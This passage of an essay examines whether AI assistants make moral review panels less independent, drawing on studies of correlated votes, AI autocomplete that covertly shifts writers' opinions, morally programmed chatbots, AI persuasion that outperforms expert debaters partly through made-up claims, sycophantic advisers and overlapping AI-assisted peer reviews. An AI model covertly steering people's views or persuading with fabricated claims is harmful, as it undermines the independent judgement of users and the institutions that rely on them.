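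This is mildly encouraging for a commission, since a chair could remind members and ministers that several votes go back to one assistant. But the participants had a diagram of who had reported to whom, and had passed a quiz on it. A government reading nine signed opinions usually has neither. Estimating a number is also very different from judging a moral argument. The commission's position is worse in another way, because an author model that always endorses its own argument pushes towards yes every time. In the experiment, computer A was as likely to be too high as too low, so double counting made people's answers vary more but didn't push them in one direction over many rounds.

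Experiments with less artificial material had similar results. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when sources only appeared to agree on it as when independent primary sources supported it. Groups may be no better than individuals at telling these cases apart. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which both small groups and individuals often treated correlated signals as independent.

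### The paradox of unanimity

If a panel may have failed as a whole, complete agreement can be weaker evidence than a divided vote. Sasahara and colleagues call this the paradox of unanimity. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculate the effect for police line-ups. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. They also allow a small chance that the line-up is faulty, perhaps because the suspect stands out, in which case 90 percent of witnesses pick him whether or not he is guilty. If one line-up in a hundred is faulty, confidence in his guilt starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95 percent. Even if only one in ten thousand is faulty, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

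Each new witness who agrees makes guilt more likely, but also makes it more likely that something was wrong with the line-up, and eventually the second effect outweighs the first. Gunn and colleagues find the same reasoning in ancient Jewish law, which required the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for ordinary capital cases, to acquit any defendant it unanimously found guilty. They caution that their curves for the court are unlikely to be exact, since the judges talked to one another.

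The effect is even larger for the insect commission. Suppose the government is 99 percent sure that all nine members judged alone, as in case A, and allows a 1 percent chance that all nine simply passed on the author model's endorsement. Even when a proposal is right, nine members who judge alone all vote yes only 4 percent of the time, while members who pass on the endorsement always do. The 1 percent chance therefore weakens the evidence from a unanimous yes from 2,050 to 1 to about 5 to 1. An eight-to-one vote is stronger evidence, at 377 to 1, because the dissent rules out the possibility that all nine passed on the endorsement.

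The contrast is this large because the example assumes that members copy either always or never. Members who copied most of the time would also produce some eight-to-one votes, and a member who knew the rule could dissent for show. A government would therefore do better to find out how a unanimous panel reached its verdict than to demand a dissenter. Even a very small chance that the members copied lowers confidence in the verdict by more than the ninth vote raises it. In Kohli's panel of AI judges, unanimous verdicts were right 91 percent of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right in almost every case.

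An institution that runs many panels can look for the same problem in its records. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits, with at least two members on each side, to how often it would split if its members were independent. The commission splits 80 percent of the time in case A, but only 54 percent in case B. The researchers call such a shortfall a dissent deficit. They warn that easy questions and members of unequal ability can also produce one, so the institution would have to rule those out first.

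A government with no records and no idea how its reviewers worked is in a harder position. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) studies a decision-maker who knows how good each source is but not how the sources are correlated. When there are two actions and two possible states of the world, the rule with the best guaranteed result follows one source and ignores the rest. For a panel of nine, this means that the other eight reviewers add nothing in the worst case. Few governments would want to be that cautious, and one that was would give up the whole gain from 70 to 90 percent in case A.

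### If moral questions have no right answer

Every percentage above depends on the assumption that a proposal is in fact right or wrong. A reader who rejects that assumption for moral questions must also reject the odds of 2,050 to 1 and the claim that an accurate assistant improves the verdict, because in her view no assistant can be accurate about such questions.

She can keep much of the argument by defining a "wrong" proposal as one that each member, judging alone, would reject with probability 0.7. The arithmetic does not change. Nine such members working alone would accept the proposal 10 percent of the time, and in case C they accept it 83 percent of the time. The complaint is now that the author model has turned a likely rejection into a likely acceptance, and that the government asked for nine people's judgement and largely received the model's. This complaint does not depend on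 a theory of moral truth. The effective number also stays the same, because on any one kind of proposal two members' errors correlate exactly as much as their votes do.

Researchers already use substitutes of this sort. Kohli counted an AI judge as correct when it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, but concedes that on contested items the majority may express what most people preferred rather than the correct answer. A study of moral review could use the verdicts of unassisted panels in the same way. It would measure how far an assistant moves reviewers from what they would have decided alone, but it could never find that the assistant improved their judgement, because any departure from the unassisted verdict would count as an error.

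## How an assistant's argument becomes a reviewer's own view

Case B assumed that each member either adopted the assistant's view or judged for herself, and always knew which she was doing. Real members may not know. A member would notice if she accepted a verdict from the assistant. She would also notice if it argued with her, though she might misjudge how far the argument had moved her. She could easily miss its influence when it summarises the case, chooses which considerations she thinks about, or drafts her text, because these feel like ordinary help with reading and writing.

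### Summaries and lists of considerations

A summary can obscure which animals the evidence is about, as well as leave out a concession such as the one about mealworms and heat. Suppose the insect argument has twelve pages on honeybees and one on crickets and mealworms, the insects the farms actually keep. The assistant summarizes this by saying that several insects respond to injury as if in pain. That is accurate, but a member who reads only the summary has no reason to ask whether the evidence about bees applies to mealworms.

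Another member has read the full text and asks the assistant what she should consider before voting. It lists the number of animals, the chance that they feel pain and the cost of faster slaughter. She weighs these carefully and reaches a verdict that seems her own. But the list leaves out whether the law would push feed producers back to fishmeal, and nothing on the screen shows the omission.

Such omissions would do more harm if they tended to favour the same values, and ordinary assistants do seem to prefer some values to others. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. Each dilemma had two options, and GPT-4o labelled the main value behind each one. All three models consistently preferred exploration and growth to benevolence and connection, without being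 told to. That preference isn't a mistake in itself, and because the models had to pick an option without giving reasons, the study doesn't show which considerations they would have listed for a reviewer.

These preferences can change when a company updates its model. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, ChatGPT's advice on two dilemmas became more utilitarian, or more concerned with the best overall outcome, from one version to the next. A member who learned to trust an assistant on last year's cases may be consulting one with different preferences this year.

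### Writing with an assistant

A third member writes her opinion in a word processor that finishes her sentences. She types "The behavioural evidence suggests" and pauses, and the program shows "that crickets probably feel pain" in grey. Even if she rejects the suggestion, she has considered it.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether an AI's writing suggestions change what people think. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side without telling the writers. These writers argued for the assistant's side about twice as often as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said that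 social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted the average survey answer towards its side by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, which are small effects by the usual convention.

Laziness explains only part of the result. On average, people wrote 63 percent of their sentences without help and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the model. The effect on their writing was larger among those who hurried, but it also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. Good arguments from the assistant don't fully explain the result either, because the assistant's influence was present from the first sentence and did not grow. Jakesch and colleagues discuss the possibility that people partly infer their opinions from what they have just written, though the experiment could not confirm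 this.

Few writers noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed. About one in five of those who disagreed thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

A small effect on each member can have a large effect on a panel's decisions. In case A, each member had a 30 percent chance of voting for a wrong proposal, and the commission passed 10 percent of such proposals. If a drafting assistant raised each member's chance to 40 percent, the commission would pass 27 percent of them, and each member might sincerely report that she had made up her own mind.

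In March 2026, a team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, including four of the five researchers from the 2023 study, published two further experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in education. Those whose assistant suggested text in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less. A commission member who reads an assistant's points and then writes alone may therefore be less influenced than one who uses it while writing.

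In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance and used four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. The researchers also warned some participants before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards, that the assistant was biased, but neither warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

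This seems to conflict with Enke and Zimmermann's finding that people corrected for a shared source once something drew their attention to it. Their participants could probably do so because they could see which numbers to adjust. A writer who knows her assistant is biased still doesn't know which of her thoughts came from it. A warning might therefore help ministers count the commission's votes properly but do little to help the members who cast them.

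A column in The Transmitter raises the objection that the participants may not have understood the technology well enough. The experiments did not compare experts with novices, so this remains possible. But the warning gave participants the most useful fact that a better understanding would have supplied, and it made no difference. The experiments also measured opinions soon after writing, so they do not show how long the shift lasts.

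### Talking a case through

Discussing the insect case with an assistant for an hour may change how a member approaches moral questions in general, not only their view about insects. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for this broader effect in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules, such as a ban on deliberately harming an innocent person (deontology), and another to reason from consequences (utilitarianism).

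The researchers measured people's moral inclinations with 20 dilemmas about whether a harmful act was appropriate. In ten of them, the act produced the best overall result, so it was right under one theory and wrong under the other. In the other ten, the benefits were too small to justify the harm, so the act was wrong under both. Someone who accepts harm in the first ten may care about outcomes or may simply be untroubled by harm. Comparing their answers on the two sets helps distinguish these possibilities and gives a separate score for each inclination.

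In Study 1, 124 people first judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models and then judged it. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. The table gives the average score for the inclination that each model promoted, on a standardised scale. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Inclination and model | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later | Share of shift kept |
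|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, after the rule-based model | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 72% |
| Consequences, after the consequence-based model | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 81% |

These shifts are large. Partial η², the share of variation in scores explained by the change over time after setting aside stable differences between people, was 0.43 in both groups immediately after the discussions. Two weeks later, it was still 0.28 for rules and 0.32 for consequences, compared with the original scores. Neither model significantly changed the inclination it was not promoting.

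Study 1 had no group that judged the dilemmas three times without a model, so some of the change might have come from practice. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem and makes the effect on rules look less durable. The difference between the groups' rule-based scores fell from d = 0.90 to 0.53, and the difference in consequence-based scores from 0.98 to 0.73. The final test reused the same 20 dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit the influence of memory and conclude that people had internalised the arguments, but some may have remembered their first answers.

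Study 2 assigned 274 Americans to the rule-based model, the consequence-based model or no model. Compared with people who worked alone, those who used the rule-based model scored higher on rules (d = 0.77) and lower on consequences (d = −0.75). The consequence-based model raised scores on consequences (d = 0.67) and left scores on rules about the same. Everyone then rated 11 policies that the models had not discussed, including mandatory vaccination, legal euthanasia and a ban on most private gun ownership. They rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it, both on seven-point scales.

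The researchers then estimated how much the change in moral inclination had affected these ratings. Through its effect on rule-based inclination, the rule-based model lowered voting intentions for all 11 policies and agreement with every policy except the death penalty. The estimated drop in agreement was 0.52 points for abortion freedom and 0.44 for mandatory vaccination. The consequence-based model had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

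These figures are indirect effects, and they do not show that average support was lower in the rule-based group than in the control group. They also depend partly on the ordinary link between moral outlook and policy opinion. A religious upbringing, for instance, could make someone both stricter about rules and more opposed to abortion, and the analysis would then overstate the conversation's effect.

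To explain the pattern, Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who care more about rules are wary of taking an active step that might break one, and adopting a new policy is such a step. People who care more about consequences can disagree about what those will be, so their opinions need not all move in the same direction. If this is right, it is hard to predict from an assistant's moral theory how it will influence a vote. A member who had reasoned from rules with her assistant could become more reluctant to support any new law, including the insect proposal, even though a rule against cruelty might seem to favor it.

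Lyu and colleagues built their models to promote one theory in every conversation, and an ordinary assistant would probably do so less consistently. Their participants were members of the public recruited online, not expert reviewers, and the studies did not test whether some kinds of people were easier to influence than others. A bioethicist who has defended one theory for twenty years might hardly change their view.

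### AI systems against expert persuaders

Professional skill in argument might protect people from AI persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea by comparing how well AI systems and humans, including experts, persuade others. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI system. The table compares each group of human persuaders with a neutral chat on a non-political topic, and gives the AI systems' lead over that group.

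| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI systems' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later gave 43 of them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI from 6.0 points to 4.1, using the AI's results from each study. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

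The AI systems' main advantage was how much they could say. They averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54 and took a minute and a half to write them. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner had made things up.

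In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

The experts in these experiments were the persuaders, so the results don't show how experts respond when an AI system tries to persuade them. Knowledge may help people resist AI persuasion, since the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But people who know more than most survey participants are still far from being experts.

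A trained reviewer has some advantages. She can take her time, return to the written argument and ask a colleague, and she may be good at spotting a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. That skill would be little help against thirty-seven claims about insect nerves and behaviour, some of them false, because valid reasoning from false claims can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Her protection would depend on whether she checked the claims or deferred to them. The AI systems in the experiment also had instructions to persuade, which an ordinary assistant usually lacks, but an assistant has much the same task when a member asks it to defend the argument under review.

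In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This fading is reassuring about lasting changes of mind, but less so for a commission that votes a week after its members consult an assistant, because the law it recommends may long outlast the effect.

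### Deference and distrust

The simplest way for a reviewer to adopt an assistant's view is to ask for its verdict and accept it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33 percent of trials where the system disagreed with them, and in 0.3 percent of trials where it agreed. Judging faces is very different from judging a moral argument. Still, a commission member who switched her vote this way would at least know that she had done so.

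A reviewer might be less willing to change her mind on a moral question. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people distrusted algorithms' advice, especially their moral judgements, because they thought machines lacked feelings and a human mind. But much of the earlier work on language models' moral influence asked people to imagine a conversation or read a fixed message. Lyu and colleagues' participants had real conversations, and their inclinations shifted. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants which partners were AI systems, which may have kept distrust from having any effect, though they cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

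Experts do not seem to reject AI advice on principle. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked 187 people, including MBA students and a panel of scholars and clergy, to assess GPT-4's advice on dilemmas from The Ethicist. They rated it about as useful as the columnist's, and 57 percent preferred it when they had to choose. But people can find advice useful without adopting it, and none of these studies tested reviewers who had to judge an argument on behalf of an institution.

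*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of resistance. Participants decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups, so people can evidently find an assistant convincing and still do what they would have done anyway. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found a large effect on donations, perhaps because their model had instructions to raise money while Maier and colleagues' chatbot acted as an adviser.

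*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in military settings, reports the most explicit distrust. Participants who received a robot's advice often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following the advice blindly. Those who did what the robot recommended gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. They may have worked out those reasons independently, but someone who had absorbed the robot's reasoning would give the same explanation. A commission therefore could not rule out an assistant's influence just by asking members why they voted as they did.

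## Do reviewers who use AI raise the same points?

Nobody appears to have published a study of a moral review panel whose members used AI. Researchers have mostly tested the systems themselves. *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research* put questions about research ethics to ChatGPT, and *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) audited how advice differs between models. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens’ Assembly* (Blank, 2026) comes closer, because a citizens' assembly consists of people deliberating on a public question. But assemblies usually develop their own recommendations, whereas a moral review panel judges someone else's argument.

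Scientific peer review is the closest case with good measurements. Several researchers separately read the same paper and report on its faults. Many conferences and journals publish these reports, so outsiders can count how many of one reviewer's criticisms another reviewer also makes (the critique overlap). If AI assistants lead reviewers to make the same criticisms, overlap should rise as more reviewers use AI.

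### Counting shared criticisms

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured how much critiques overlapped in about 510,000 reviews from three machine learning conferences and five journal sources. More than half of the reviews came from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose reviews for the 2027 conference became public in November 2026.

An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, first read each review separately and listed the criticisms in it. Each criticism had to describe one problem that the authors could answer with one fix, and Luna had to quote the reviewer's words for it. In a separate step, Luna received the lists for all reviews of a paper, without the reviews themselves, and grouped the criticisms that described the same problem in the same part of the paper. If two reviewers asked for a comparison with the same rival method, that counted as one problem, even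 if one of them phrased it as a question, but requests for comparisons with two different methods counted as two.

For any two reviews of a paper, the overlap is then

overlap = problems raised in both reviews / problems raised in the review with fewer

Gusev measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of problems they share by the number in the shorter list. If one reviewer raises four problems, another raises ten, and they share one, the overlap is 25 percent. Gusev averaged the overlap over all pairs of reviews of each paper, then over papers. Overlap can rise simply because reviewers list fewer problems, so Gusev repeated the main comparisons with list lengths held fixed and found differences in the same direction.

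In the extraction step, Luna found 96.7 percent of the 1,930 criticisms that people had marked in an existing set of reviews. Nobody has checked the grouping step against human judgement. Gusev instead had three other models group the same lists for a sample of papers, and Luna found 78 percent of the matches that most of them made. Each of the four models also did the whole job alone. All four showed a rise in overlap from ICLR 2026 to 2027, but their estimates of its level differed, so the direction is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The models may still share errors, and AI systems also wrote the paper's code and text.

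### The rise at ICLR

The table compares the two ICLR years. The first four rows give averages for sets of three reviews of one paper.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
| Different problems in three reviews | 19.92 | 18.98 |
| New problems added by a third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |
| Problems shared by two reviews | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Critique overlap | 12.0% | 21.3% |

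Overlap between ICLR reviewers' criticisms nearly doubled from 2026 to 2027, but reviewers still mostly raised different points. About three-quarters of a third reviewer's criticisms were new in 2027, down from 85 percent in 2026, and the three reviewers together raised about 5 percent fewer distinct problems. Overlap stayed between 8.9 and 10.8 percent from 2020 to 2025. Those earlier figures come from final reviews, while the 2026 and 2027 figures come from reviews still under discussion, so only the last two years are directly comparable. Overlap also rose in the latest year at two other machine learning conferences, by 1.1 percentage points at NeurIPS and 3.2 at ICML.

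To see whether AI contributed to this, Gusev ran every review through MELD, a program that detects AI-written text. At the threshold used, MELD flagged only about one in a thousand reviews from before 2023, but 44.6 percent of ICLR reviews for 2026 and 62.7 percent for 2027.

In 2027, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped by 27.5 percent on average, and two unflagged reviews by 14.5 percent. Part of that difference comes from the papers, since one with a glaring fault may draw the same complaint from everyone. Luna also missed more matches in papers with no flagged reviews. Gusev therefore compared flagged and unflagged pairs within papers that had at least two reviews of each kind. Flagged pairs still overlapped more, by 3.0 points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027. A related method gave a difference of 5.4 points for the five journal sources together, though the data at two of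 them were consistent with no difference.

### Ruling out style and detector error

Two reviews in the same AI style might be easier to match even if their content were no more similar. Gusev tested this by having Luna rewrite two human reviews of each of 600 ICLR papers from before 2023 while keeping their points. Polishing the language raised overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting each review from an outline of its points raised it by 0.9, so style can explain only part of the gap.

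The detector might also pick out people who write formulaic reviews and make common complaints, with or without AI. Such people were reviewing before ChatGPT existed, so Gusev repeated the comparison on ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023, treating the 45 percent with the highest MELD scores as flagged. High-scoring pairs overlapped 3.3 points less than the others in 2020 and about as much as the others in 2023, so a high score alone evidently does not produce the gap. A different detector, which flagged far fewer reviews, gave gaps of 2.2 and 5.4 points for the two recent ICLR periods.

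These checks make it likely that AI-flagged reviews repeat one another more, but they don't show that AI use is the cause. Gusev observed what reviewers had chosen to do, whereas in a randomised trial at ICML, permitting AI hardly changed decisions. Reviewers who choose to use AI may be busier or less expert than others on the same paper, and might have made only the obvious criticisms without it. A flag is also weak evidence of how someone used AI, since MELD flagged 39.5 percent of human reviews that a model had only polished.

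The rise from one year to the next has other possible explanations. The number of ICLR papers in the sample doubled, so the organisers may have had to rely on less experienced reviewers. The 2027 form also replaced "weaknesses" with "critical weaknesses", which could have directed everyone to the same central faults. The new form cannot explain the gap between flagged and unflagged reviews of the same paper, because all of that paper's reviewers filled in the same form.

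Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent. If every pair had risen by that much, the total would have gone up by 3.7 points instead of 9.3. Gusev speculates that some reviewers take their points from an AI system and write them up in their own words, which no text detector can catch. It might well be usual for members of the insect commission to ask a chatbot for the best objections and then write their opinions themselves.

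### When AI systems write the reviews

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared whole reviews. They converted each review into a list of numbers that reflects its topics and wording, then scored how similar two lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score. Among 75,800 real reviews for ICLR 2026, those that a detector labelled as fully AI-written were slightly more alike across different papers (0.486) than the rest (0.467). The difference was larger when the researchers had AI agents review 60 of the papers. Two AI reviews of the same paper scored 0.882 on average, compared with 0.811 for two of the conference's own reviews. The gap widened when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions. Some of the similarity came from stock questions. Claude used the words "how does the method handle" for 21.7 percent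 of papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's reviews appeared for fewer than 1 percent.

Reviews can resemble each other in this way without finding the same faults. Gusev calculated a similar score for ICLR and found that reviews of the same paper had been growing more alike since 2020, well before ChatGPT. The score barely changed between 2026 and 2027, when critique overlap rose sharply. Baumann and colleagues therefore have good evidence that AI reviews sound alike and cover similar topics, but weaker evidence that they repeat particular criticisms.

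Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and AI criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The human reviews were already published, and the researchers had agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. They then paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. Another model, which they had tested against 164 hand-labelled pairs, judged whether both criticisms found the same fault with the same thing. The criticisms matched in 20.9 percent of pairs from two different AI models, 3.4 percent of pairs from two different people, and 5.1 percent of pairs from an AI model and a person.

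Replacing one human reviewer with an AI system would therefore leave a panel nearly as varied as before, while the members of a panel of AI systems would raise many of the same points. The insect commission falls somewhere between the two, since its members are people who can add to an assistant's points or reject them. They would also ask it their own questions, whereas the three agents all worked from the same instructions.

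### Why the percentages differ so much

Kim and colleagues' 20.9 percent for AI models and Gusev's 21.3 percent for ICLR 2027 measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. Gusev's figure is a share of one reviewer's list, while Kim and colleagues' is a share of all possible pairs of criticisms. If two reviewers raise eight problems each and have two in common, Gusev's formula gives 2 out of 8, or 25 percent. Kim and colleagues' formula gives 2 out of 64, or 3 percent, because there are 8 × 8 ways to pair a criticism from one list with a criticism from the other. The human reviews in Kim and colleagues' data show a similar gap, with 3.4 percent of pairs matching but 25.8 percent of one person's criticisms having a match in another's review.

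Shorter lists raise the pair figure. If the two reviewers raise four problems each and share one, the overlap is still 25 percent, but the pair figure doubles to 6 percent. Kim and colleagues limited the AI systems to five criticisms per paper, and the AI reviews averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. The pair figure was six times as high for the AI systems as for people, but after roughly correcting for list length, the AI systems repeated about three times as much of each other's reviews as people did.

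Measured overlap also depends on the rule for matching criticisms. When Gusev counted criticisms as shared if they merely concerned the same part of the paper, overlap at ICLR 2027 rose from 21.3 to 44.0 percent. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that used another method, in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with human reviews by 30.9 percent for Nature journals and 39.2 percent for ICLR. Such figures are useful for comparing groups within one study, but they do not establish a general rate at which reviewers repeat each other.

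### When agreement is a good sign

Two reviewers may raise the same problem because the problem is real. If the insect argument uses evidence about honeybees to draw conclusions about crickets, several members of a good commission should notice. An assistant that helped more of them notice would increase the overlap between their reviews and improve the reviews too. Kim and colleagues found some support for this when they had scientists rate the criticisms. AI criticisms that a human reviewer had also made were about as likely to be correct as those no human had made. Among the correct ones, those a human had also made were more often rated highly significant (63.5 percent, against 57.6 percent).

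Overlap also doesn't measure what reviewers fail to mention. Suppose two members ask the same assistant for objections, and both miss the honeybee problem because the assistant did. If one writes about the cost of new equipment and the other about enforcement, their overlap is zero, even though they made the same mistake. Critique overlap therefore can't replace error correlation as ρ in the formula for the effective number of reviewers.

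Researchers would need to know an argument's flaws beforehand to tell whether reviewers who use AI agree more because they review better or because they repeat the assistant. In an experiment, they could plant several flaws in a moral argument, give the argument to reviewers with and without an assistant, and record which flaws the assistant finds by itself. If the assisted reviewers caught more flaws than the unassisted reviewers, including some that the assistant had missed, their extra agreement would reflect better reviewing. If they caught the flaws the assistant had found but missed the others more often than unassisted reviewers did, they would mostly be repeating the assistant.

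When the flaws are unknown, the evidence reviewers cite is a weaker clue to whether they reached a criticism separately. Kim and colleagues distinguished criticisms that made the same point on different evidence from near-paraphrases that relied on the same evidence. If one commission member doubts the step from bees to crickets because of a study of cricket nerves, and another doubts it because she has kept mealworms, they probably reached the objection separately. If both quote the same sentence and draw the same lesson from it, a common source is more likely, though that source might be the argument under review.

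### What carries over to moral review

Reviewers who ask similar AI systems about the same text will tend to get similar points, and some will use them. This applies to a moral argument about insects as well as to a machine learning paper, so some increase in repetition seems likely in moral review too, though its size is much harder to predict.

Scientific reviewers can often check a criticism against data or the paper itself. When Claude Opus 4.5 said that a paper on air pollution had not corrected for a known bias, a scientist in Kim and colleagues' study could point to the lines that described the correction. The insect commission can check claims about behaviour in the same way, but no measurement will settle whether a modest chance of pain outweighs a farmer's costs. If an assistant gave several members the same poor reason on that question, they could easily miss the mistake. Much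 moral disagreement is about how much something matters, and even the scientists found that harder to judge than correctness. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed 86 percent of the time on whether it was correct and 60 percent of the time on how significant it was, though some of the drop is because significance was rated on three grades and correctness on two.

Commission members also know less about their subject than peer reviewers usually do. An ICLR reviewer can add criticisms from her own research and discard an AI assistant's bad suggestions. A commission member who has never studied insect nervous systems has less to add to the assistant's list, so her opinion might repeat more of it.

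A member who grew up on a farm and a member who is vegan will probably raise different objections whatever an assistant tells them, because their experience and convictions differ. AI can also broaden a discussion. In one experiment in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), groups with an AI bot voiced roughly 10 percent more distinct arguments than groups without one. In a second experiment, the increase was 8 percent when the bot was labelled as an AI moderator.

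But a moral panel also loses more if its members do become alike. *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research* says that protecting participants requires "multifaceted opinions" from committee members, and *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) treats people's disagreement over moral scenarios as meaningful in itself, not simply as error. On that view, a commission whose members all raised the same objections would have lost something even if its verdict was no worse. AI systems on their own seem to lack this variety. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), groups of AI models began deliberating with survey answers about a third as far apart as those of human groups.

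An AI assistant might also change the kinds of objections reviewers raise. Zhu and colleagues found that human reviewers paid more attention to novelty and clear presentation, while GPT-5-mini concentrated on empirical rigour and technical detail. Criticisms at ICLR have shifted in the same direction. Complaints about clarity fell from 24 percent of criticisms in 2020–2022 to 10 percent in 2027, while requests about statistical rigour rose from 2 to 7 percent. Complaints about clarity may have fallen partly because authors who write with AI submit clearer papers. A similar shift on the insect commission might mean more objections about probabilities and numbers of animals, and fewer about how the law would affect a family that breeds crickets for a living.

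Peer review is a poor guide to legislators in particular. A peer reviewer should report her own assessment, but legislators answer to voters and may properly raise an objection because their constituents hold it. Two members from farming districts could both complain about the cost of new slaughter equipment without consulting a chatbot, and two members of one party might repeat its briefing. Some repetition is therefore normal in a legislature, so a count of shared objections would not show how much of it came from AI. Pressure from constituents may also protect variety, because a legislator with a cricket farm in her district has a reason to ask about it even if her AI assistant never mentions it.

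## Does a shared source matter if each reviewer checks the argument?

Reviewers who take the same points from an AI assistant can still check those points before using them. If they all check carefully, it may seem not to matter where the points came from. The case for concern, stated for an argument that an AI system wrote, is this:

1. Review adds assurance only where reviewers can catch errors that the author missed.
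2. Reviewers who consult the author model, or a model like it, tend to miss what it missed.
3. In ethics, no outside test reveals the errors that both have missed.
4. So these reviewers' approval adds less assurance than it seems to.

Without such a test, nobody learns how unreliable the approval was. Engineers who rely on poor reviews will eventually see a bridge fail and trust such reviews less, but a government that relies on a poor review of the insect argument may never discover that the review was poor.

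### Following the steps for oneself

An argument is equally good whoever offers it. If a commission member has followed each step of the insect argument and found it sound, she has her own grounds for accepting it, even if an assistant explained the steps to her and eight colleagues. Similarly, nine students who learn a proof from the same textbook and check every line all know that the theorem is true. On this view, review can add assurance even if the reviewers would never have found an error that the author missed, because each of them now has reasons to accept the conclusion beyond being told it is right.

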